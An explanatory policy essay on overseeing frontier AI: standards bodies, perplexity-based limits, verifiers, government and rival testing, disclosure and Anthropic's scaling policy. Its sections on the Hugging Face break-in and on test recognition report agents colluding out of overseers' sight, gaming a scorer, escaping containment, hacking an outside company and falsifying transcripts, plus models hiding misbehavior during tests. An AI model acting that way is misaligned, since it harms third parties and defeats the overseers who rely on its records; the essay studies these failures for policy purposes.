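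Amodei and Hassabis differ mainly on how soon the government should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted their positions in July. Both want rules only for a small class of very capable models, and both want the United States to take the lead. But Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block models from the day the agency opens. Under Hassabis's plan, nobody could block a model until the voluntary tests had been shown to work. That wait is a serious drawback if the danger is as close as Amodei thinks, but an agency with immediate powers may block the wrong models if the tests are still poor.

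### Looking for a common yardstick

Companies that agree to limit the pace of AI development need a way to measure it, and so does a body that decides which models count as frontier models. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, which is often expressed as perplexity. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that limits could be based partly on this measure.

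To calculate it, testers have the model read a passage it hasn't seen before. At each point, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gives the actual next tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

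OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. A small fall in loss can therefore accompany a very large gain in what a model can do. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies wouldn't cross a first limit until they could monitor AI behavior well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

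Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, the more familiar yardstick. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, a limit on computing power will allow it to build a more capable model than intended, but a limit on perplexity won't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR's staff who makes this point, and considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. Pachocki also acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors more information about OpenAI's position, so the offer put the company at some disadvantage.

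In the reply of 4 December, Kaplan showed how much perplexity leaves out. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures from that reply comparing the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

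If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Most of o3's advantage came from training after the stage that loss measures. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Kaplan also objected that a company can shift its figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Another objection was that companies that can't improve pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous. That seems plausible, because a model that learns to get high scores can also learn to cheat whoever is scoring it.

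Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an idea of how much a limit could achieve. It estimates that when perplexity stayed the same, reasoning models that anyone can download improved about 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. So if the best models gained 10 points a year on a capability index, models under a fixed limit would still gain about 5. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models. The estimate may well overstate how much a limit would slow progress, since companies would try harder to improve everything it didn't cover.

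A standards body could solve some of these problems. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so people can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the loss values, according to Kaplan. A neutral body could write one secret test, run it on every model, and measure the loss per character instead of per token, because models divide text into tokens differently. It would need access to the raw pretrained models, which companies guard more closely than the products they sell.

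However, even a neutral tester can't fix the limits of perplexity as a measure. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is better, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Somebody would have to decide what happens when a model exceeds the limit on one measure but not the other two, and each company will favor the measure on which it does best. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier or government overseer in their statement of 30 November, while Kaplan's reply mentioned evaluators inside the companies.

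### Licensed verifiers

Some supporters of public oversight would rather not give one industry body so much control. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed a market of private regulators instead. In a version for AI testing, the government would set a goal, such as a maximum acceptable chance that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. It would license private verifiers that can show their methods meet the goal. The law would require every frontier developer to hire a verifier but let the developer choose which one. Officials would check the verifiers' work and revoke the license of any that let dangerous models through.

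This approach is attractive because verifiers compete to find better and cheaper tests, while officials only have to judge whether the tests work. Judging tests is still hard, but it takes fewer experts than inventing them. If one verifier uses a bad method, the others may not, whereas a mistake by a single standards body would affect every model. Legislators have already drafted bills that would use such verifiers.

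Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends a looser arrangement. Each frontier developer would engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which would publish a review of the company's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would jointly set the standards for evaluators. Under SAFA's plan, governments would have no role in certifying auditors, so companies would help decide who was qualified to audit them.

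Developers may choose the most lenient verifier. Suppose a verifier earns an extra $5 million a year by going easy on a client, and would lose a license worth $20 million if officials found out. Leniency is then profitable if the chance of getting caught in a year is below 25%. In general, if the gain is *g* and the license is worth *V*, officials have to catch a lenient verifier with a probability greater than *g*/*V* to make leniency unprofitable. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a single client may provide half of a verifier's income, and the temptation to go easy on that client will be strong.

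A government can reduce it by not letting companies choose their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories picked and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecking would be harder for AI, because deception in a model is much harder to measure than smoke. But random assignment and central payment should be easy to copy, even if they give up some of the competition that Clark and Hadfield wanted.

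### Capture and smaller developers

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere has its own interest as a competitor of these companies, but the complaint is reasonable. FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm can easily run it. SAFA would start with three members, which could choose tests that suit their own models or set thresholds just below a rival's next release.

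The choice of staff makes this harder to avoid. 金融界 reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. According to 李, the possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and also advises CAISI. Some people on the list had not yet heard from the organizers. All of them know the subject well, but METR might need a certificate from SAFA, and Christiano would have ties to a member, a government tester and the standards body. Few people can test frontier models and have no such ties, so strict conflict-of-interest rules are probably more realistic than a search for outsiders.

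To prevent capture, Hassabis proposes a board with independent experts and open-source representatives, under federal oversight. The oversight matters most. If a public authority had to publish each proposed rule, hear objections and approve it, a company like Cohere could challenge a threshold that seemed designed to hurt it. SAFA in its present form would offer no such appeal. If a large share of SAFA's income came from a few members, they would also have influence over it. A compulsory levy could reduce that influence, because members couldn't threaten to stop paying.

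Smaller developers also worry about the expense of testing. Exempting models below the frontier mostly solves this, as long as the thresholds rise as ordinary models improve. Otherwise, a start-up in 2028 could need a review for a model that was unremarkable by 2026 standards. Fees could also depend on revenue, as some of FINRA's do.

Developers of open models are a harder case. They may reach the frontier without much income, and some safeguards that a standard could require, such as watching for suspicious users, don't work once people run the model on their own computers. A body made up of companies that sell access to closed models might be too quick to conclude that open ones are unsafe. Wrongly concluding that an open model is safe would be worse in one respect, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can withdraw a closed one. These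 risks are good reasons to test a very capable open model before release and to let its developers help write the test.

Neither SAFA nor a purely voluntary version of Hassabis's body could make them submit to one. An American law could at least keep an untested model out of American companies' products, wherever its developer was based. It would do much less about private downloads from abroad, which is one reason Hassabis hopes other countries will adopt the same standards.

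## Whether a rival is an adequate tester

The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI haven't decided who would test models for it. They could rely on one another's staff, an independent evaluator such as METR, or a government institute. The table compares the three.

| | Rival developer | Independent evaluator such as METR | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Builds frontier models and has its own advanced tests | Specializes in testing, with a small staff | Has testing staff and can call in experts on weapons and hacking |
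| Depth of access | In 2025, the connection customers use, with some safeguards relaxed | Varies by agreement, but can include internal records | Can include unreleased models |
| Timing | After release, so far | Before release or after an incident | Before release, if the developer agrees |
| Independence | Gains if the other company looks bad, but has its own models to protect | Has no product to protect, but needs companies to invite it back | Doesn't need companies' money, but answers to politicians |
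| Freedom to publish | Whatever the two companies agree | Often subject to the company's redactions | Up to the government |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None in the United States or Britain |

### A rival's strengths and weaknesses

A rival's engineers know where to look for faults because they train similar models, have seen them fail, and have written tests for those failures, some of which no outsider has seen. The rival also has a commercial reason to search hard, because a serious fault in a competitor's model may bring it customers.

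A company may want to find a rival's faults but not want to describe them fairly. In 2025 OpenAI's staff reread Claude's answers and reported that an automatic grader had made Claude look worse than it was. A less scrupulous tester could have published the raw scores, and few readers would have known they were misleading.

Fear of retaliation may instead make companies too lenient. Suppose two companies test each other every year and each always finds something embarrassing. Publishing it gains the tester 1 in new business and costs the other company 3, so if both publish, each ends up 2 worse off than if both kept quiet. A company that publishes first gains 1 that year but loses 2 in every later year, when both publish. It will therefore keep quiet if it values each year at more than a third of the one before. The same condition kept two companies testing in the repeated game based on the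 work of Askell and colleagues. Rivals that deal with each other every year may therefore come to trust each other to test, or to keep quiet about what they find.

The 2025 exercise was more encouraging than this, since neither company hid results that favored the other, but it was a single round.

Trade secrets also limit what a rival can learn, even if both companies are honest. A tester would want to know how the developer trained the model and to read the model's unedited reasoning, but a competitor could use both to improve its own products.

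Finally, rivals may have the same blind spots because they build similar systems in similar ways. By July 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from closed test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A company that hasn't noticed a weakness in its own containment is unlikely to look for it in a competitor's.

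### Government testing before release

Governments have tested models before release, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not do for each other in 2025. The American and British AI safety institutes, for example, examined OpenAI's o1 before its launch on December 5, 2024. Their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, describes separate tests by each institute in three areas: hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The testers asked the model questions, had it use software tools to complete tasks, and had scientific experts study it as it worked. They compared it with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

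The American institute had help that a company would find hard to match. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with biology.

On the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. On the British institute's tests, it solved 36% of the "apprentice" level tasks, compared with 46% for the best of the others. With only 40 challenges, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the institutes warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. They singled out one new ability, in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that none of the other models had.

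The institutes also had to work around faults in the version they received, which had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They wrote that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

OpenAI got the findings before it launched o1, but the institutes did not publish them until December 18, almost two weeks after the launch. The British institute held back its biology results. Both institutes called the findings preliminary because they had limited time, and neither said whether OpenAI should release the model. The published results covered o1's capabilities. It would have been useful to also test how the model tended to behave, as the two companies did with each other's models in 2025.

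By late 2026, the American government's testing process was more formal but much more secretive. A presidential order from June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If a model reaches a secret threshold, officials ask the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to the first "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Taft notes in its summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A developer could therefore release a model even if the tests went badly.

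The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standards and decides which models meet them, so nobody outside the NSA can catch a mistake. It wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors. These centers have secure facilities and don't rely on developers for money, which makes them a promising compromise between a government agency and a private evaluator.

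The public can't easily judge the process, either. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

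The American institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

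Britain's institute has more money but depends on American companies to share their models. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It has since dropped that request, according to a Telegraph story summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A government institute can therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to the model or the quality of the institute's tests.

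### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and OpenAI did not know about it at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later allowed an investigation by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did.

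OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, this was impossible, which ExploitGym's designers hadn't intended.

Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal service. On July 8 one agent used that service to set up a message board. About 1,200 agents joined it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

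Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They could probably have submitted the flags and passed, because OpenAI's scorer apparently didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents thought it did, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. They hoped to find clues in records of other test runs on Hugging Face, and one agent found working login details for the site exposed on the internet.

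On July 11 the agents uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, gained the ability to run their own code on its servers, and moved further into its systems. About 700 agents took part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined quickly, though the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

The investigation is also good evidence of how much an independent evaluator can see. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, spoke to nine researchers, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. METR took no payment. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

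OpenAI also set limits. The investigators had seven questions, which did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyze most of it. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

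OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and cut some details about how it had trained the main model. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that knowing their work might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings.

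METR has no competing model to protect, but it still has a reason to be careful about offending the companies it examines, because they can refuse to invite it again. A reader raised this problem in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, arguing that no other industry would call the report independent when OpenAI could also cut what it disliked. That judgment is too harsh, since the report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. A law that gave investigators access after serious incidents would largely remove METR's reason to be careful.

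### Could a rival have found the danger?

Mutual testing in its 2025 form, in which rivals tested only released models, would have missed the main model in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on what OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls an internal-only research prototype, which OpenAI did not intend to release.

Most or all of the remaining agents ran on Sol, which OpenAI has released. A rival could give Sol impossible tasks, much as OpenAI gave Claude an impossible programming task in 2025, and might well discover that Sol is willing to cheat. It would be much less likely to discover that hundreds of agents could find each other through a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems and attack another company. The agents probably couldn't have made as much progress separately, and OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's safeguards for the test. A rival would have to guess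 most of this before it could set up a similar test.

Even a developer's own tests can miss problems of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model internally saw new kinds of failures that existing evaluations hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to write new tests.

Rivals might have helped more by sharing incident reports. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have done so too. It isn't clear how early the companies noticed, but if they had warned each other about the first cases, someone might have checked whether agents in a large test could communicate.

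The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed might have caught the attack, but only if they could watch tests as they ran. OpenAI's own monitoring was not a full substitute for them, because outside testers later found gaps in it.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test can mislead a rival, an evaluator or a government institute. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real situations, but it recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see it misbehave in only 0.5% of tests. If all three testers run 1,000 tests each, together they will see about 15 failures instead of 150. Their results will agree closely because all three will underestimate the failure rate by about the same amount.

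If a model's true rate of misbehavior is *m*, and it recognizes a fraction *r* of tests and behaves well in those, testers will measure a rate of *m*(1 − *r*). They can get some idea of *r* by counting how often the model writes that a situation looks like a test, but the model may also recognize a test without writing that down.

If the model recognized only half of the rival's scenarios because they were unfamiliar, the rival would measure a rate of 2.5%, five times as high as the others. That gap would be a useful warning, though it could also mean that the rival's scenarios were more tempting. Tests of ability have the same problem, because a model could deliberately do badly to seem less dangerous.

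But a model that recognizes a test doesn't always behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized the test and misbehaved to pass it. Some also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious experiments, and the agents wrote about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. Still, the investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases, and a rival or a government institute reading the same transcripts would have had the same trouble. All of them would benefit if developers kept these records where agents couldn't change them.

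### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also need help from a company's employees, who know what records exist and how to interpret them. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not explain what the three had done.

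The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he was fired for how he had done it. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

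Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, but the rules may have forbidden sharing some of what he told it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. That description seems fair for Korbak and Balesni, but the published accounts contain little about Wang's role.

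Even if OpenAI was right, the firings may make outside scrutiny harder. An employee who has seen three colleagues fired may tell the next evaluator less, or ask a lawyer before answering. In their letter, the researchers also feared that communications about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party monitors work inside the company. Employees would probably be even more cautious with a rival's testers, because companies have stronger reasons to punish staff who reveal secrets to a competitor.

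A company has a right to protect its secrets, but its employees need to know before an evaluation starts what they may tell the evaluator. The company and the evaluator could agree on written rules, and the law could protect employees who follow them. This will soon matter at more companies, because six have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

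## Whether voluntary disclosure and promises survive competition

An AI company decides most of what rivals, independent evaluators and even governments can see of its safety work. Economic theory gives some reason to expect it to show them nearly everything. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that if buyers treat silence as bad news, every firm except the worst will disclose the quality of its product.

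Suppose three AI companies have safety ratings of 9, 6 and 3. Buyers know the three ratings but not which company has which, and they pay each company according to the rating they expect it to have. If nobody discloses, buyers expect the average, 6, so the company rated 9 gains 3 by proving its rating. Buyers then expect 4.5 from the two silent companies, so the company rated 6 gains 1.5 by proving its own. Buyers can then infer that the remaining company is rated 3, even if it discloses nothing.

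The argument fails if companies can't prove their ratings. The company rated 3 could then claim a 9, buyers would learn to ignore such claims, and they would go back to treating all three companies as a 6. A system card is between proof and a bare claim, because it is detailed but the company usually chose, ran and scored most of the tests itself. Testing by a rival could bring it closer to proof.

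Disclosure can also cost a company more than it gains. Suppose that publishing costs 2, because it helps competitors or reveals weak points. The company rated 9 still discloses, but the company rated 6 stays silent because it would spend 2 to gain 1.5. If buyers paid only a third as much for each point of safety, even the best company would gain only 1 by disclosing first, so no company would disclose. In general, a company with rating *q* discloses if *w*(*q* − *s*) > *k*, where *s* is the rating buyers expect from a silent company, *w* is what they pay for each point of safety, and *k* is the cost of disclosing.

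Buyers sometimes care about a company's safety commitments. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Axios reported that within days its app was at the top of Apple's download chart. But the Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and within hours of that decision OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anyone can understand a refusal to build autonomous weapons, but far fewer customers could tell from a system card whether a company had tested properly for deception.

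### Three sets of scores

Researchers have measured how much AI companies disclose and whether they keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept their 2023 promises to the Biden administration. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies disclose about their main models, from training data to economic effects. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded companies' overall safety practices.

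| | Wang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Keeping the 2023 promises | Transparency | Safety practices |
| Companies | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Average | 53% | 41 out of 100 | 1.27, about a D+ |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | IBM, 95 | Anthropic, 2.66 (C+) |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Mistral, 0.33 (F) |
| Change since the last edition | None, a single study | Average down from 58 | Four companies down, one up, three unchanged, one new |

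Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, so scoring the 16 companies took 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision separately. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The team used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so a zero may mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence of it.

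That matters most for the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. Companies scored 17% on average here, and 11 scored zero. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security. This weakens the theory of disclosure, because buyers can't assume that a company has poor security just because it says nothing, when a careful company might also keep quiet. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three indicators on weights, so other companies could probably have said more without helping thieves.

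The public reporting indicator that every company satisfied was describing what its models can do, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied the indicator on sharing information with government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Wealth probably explains part of that difference, since the members are also among the richest companies and have plenty of staff to write reports. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign were already meeting more of the commitments. Their study has no scores from before 2023, so it can't show whether the promises changed what companies did.

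Wan and colleagues followed companies over time and found an average transparency score of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Some of the latest fall comes from the measurement, because they rewrote the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Still, the scores of all six companies whose changes they list fell, by between 2 points for Amazon and 37 for Mistral. OpenAI lost 14 points, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta went from 60 to 31. Even some of the better-scoring companies stopped publishing facts they had published before, such as how much computing power and energy AI21 Labs had used in training.

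The five Forum members in the transparency index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think they want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. This fits the theory, because businesses are more likely than consumers to ask how a supplier trained its model. But none of the three is a frontier developer, so they may also have fewer secrets that a rival would want.

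The Future of Life Institute's grades depend more on judgment. Each panelist weighed the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its 37 indicators include whether a company answered its survey and endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. A gap of 0.01, such as the one between the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba, means nothing. But Anthropic and Mistral are more than two letter grades apart, and no plausible change to the weights would close that gap.

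If a race to the top were working across the industry, the weaker companies should be catching up, but these grades show little sign that Anthropic is raising standards at other companies. Of the five companies with a D or D- in the previous edition, Meta rose to a D+, Alibaba stayed where it was, and Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. Anthropic kept its C+ and OpenAI fell from C+ to C. The institute had added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, which may explain part of the change.

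### What companies delivered after Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Under the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, they also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risk below those thresholds. More companies signed before the frameworks were due in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

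By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks and six signatories had not, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Two more had published narrower documents, a summary of existing practices from IBM and a framework from Samsung for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. No company appears to have been penalized for not publishing one.

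The main American developers did publish frameworks, but these are harder to follow than to write, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened their promises to hold back a dangerous model. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so they can argue that they complied with its wording. Axios noted that this voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

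The companies also promised in Seoul to report their models' capabilities and limitations, but the text gave no deadline. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, in what it called an experimental release, and published the model card (Google's name for a system card) about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model.

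OpenAI may have been right about that, since the Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But a few months later, GPT-4.1 was one of the models that gave Anthropic's testers detailed help with biological weapons. Customers would want to know about such weaknesses even in a model behind the frontier, and in this case they learned of them from one of OpenAI's rivals.

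### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the best-known promise of this kind. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) from May 2025 describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, it would pause, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. (GovAI is a research center on AI policy in London.)

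On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now mostly in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Two new kinds of document partly make up for the lost promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and safety research. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but doesn't treat them as firm commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of Anthropic's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify them. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't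 judge the conclusions. For now, "highly capable" means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has a clear lead. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
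- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

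This leaves out the most dangerous case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. A close race rules out the first promise, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the second. Companies are most tempted to cut corners in this situation, so this is also when people would most want to rely on the promises.

The main reason the policy gives for the change is that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would someday do harm.

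In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons. First, the danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Third, some of the safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, the think tank RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the world's most capable state hackers wasn't yet possible and would probably require government help.

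The last reason is the strongest, because a company that promises the impossible must eventually break its word or stop work for good. The first reason, ambiguity, is weaker. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and by its own account these were feasible at a reasonable cost. Ambiguity made it harder to persuade others to act, but it didn't stop Anthropic from keeping its promise.

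Anthropic could also have kept the wording of its promise but defined the higher safety levels so loosely that any model would comply. It considered this and concluded that it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Openly withdrawing a promise is better, because nobody then relies on it by mistake.

The reaction was mostly critical. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who sat on the panel, told the institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates what Anthropic's policy allows. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, it has to publish that reasoning, and both its board and the trust that elects most of the board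 must approve. But Russell is right that the old policy would have ruled out some releases that the new one allows.

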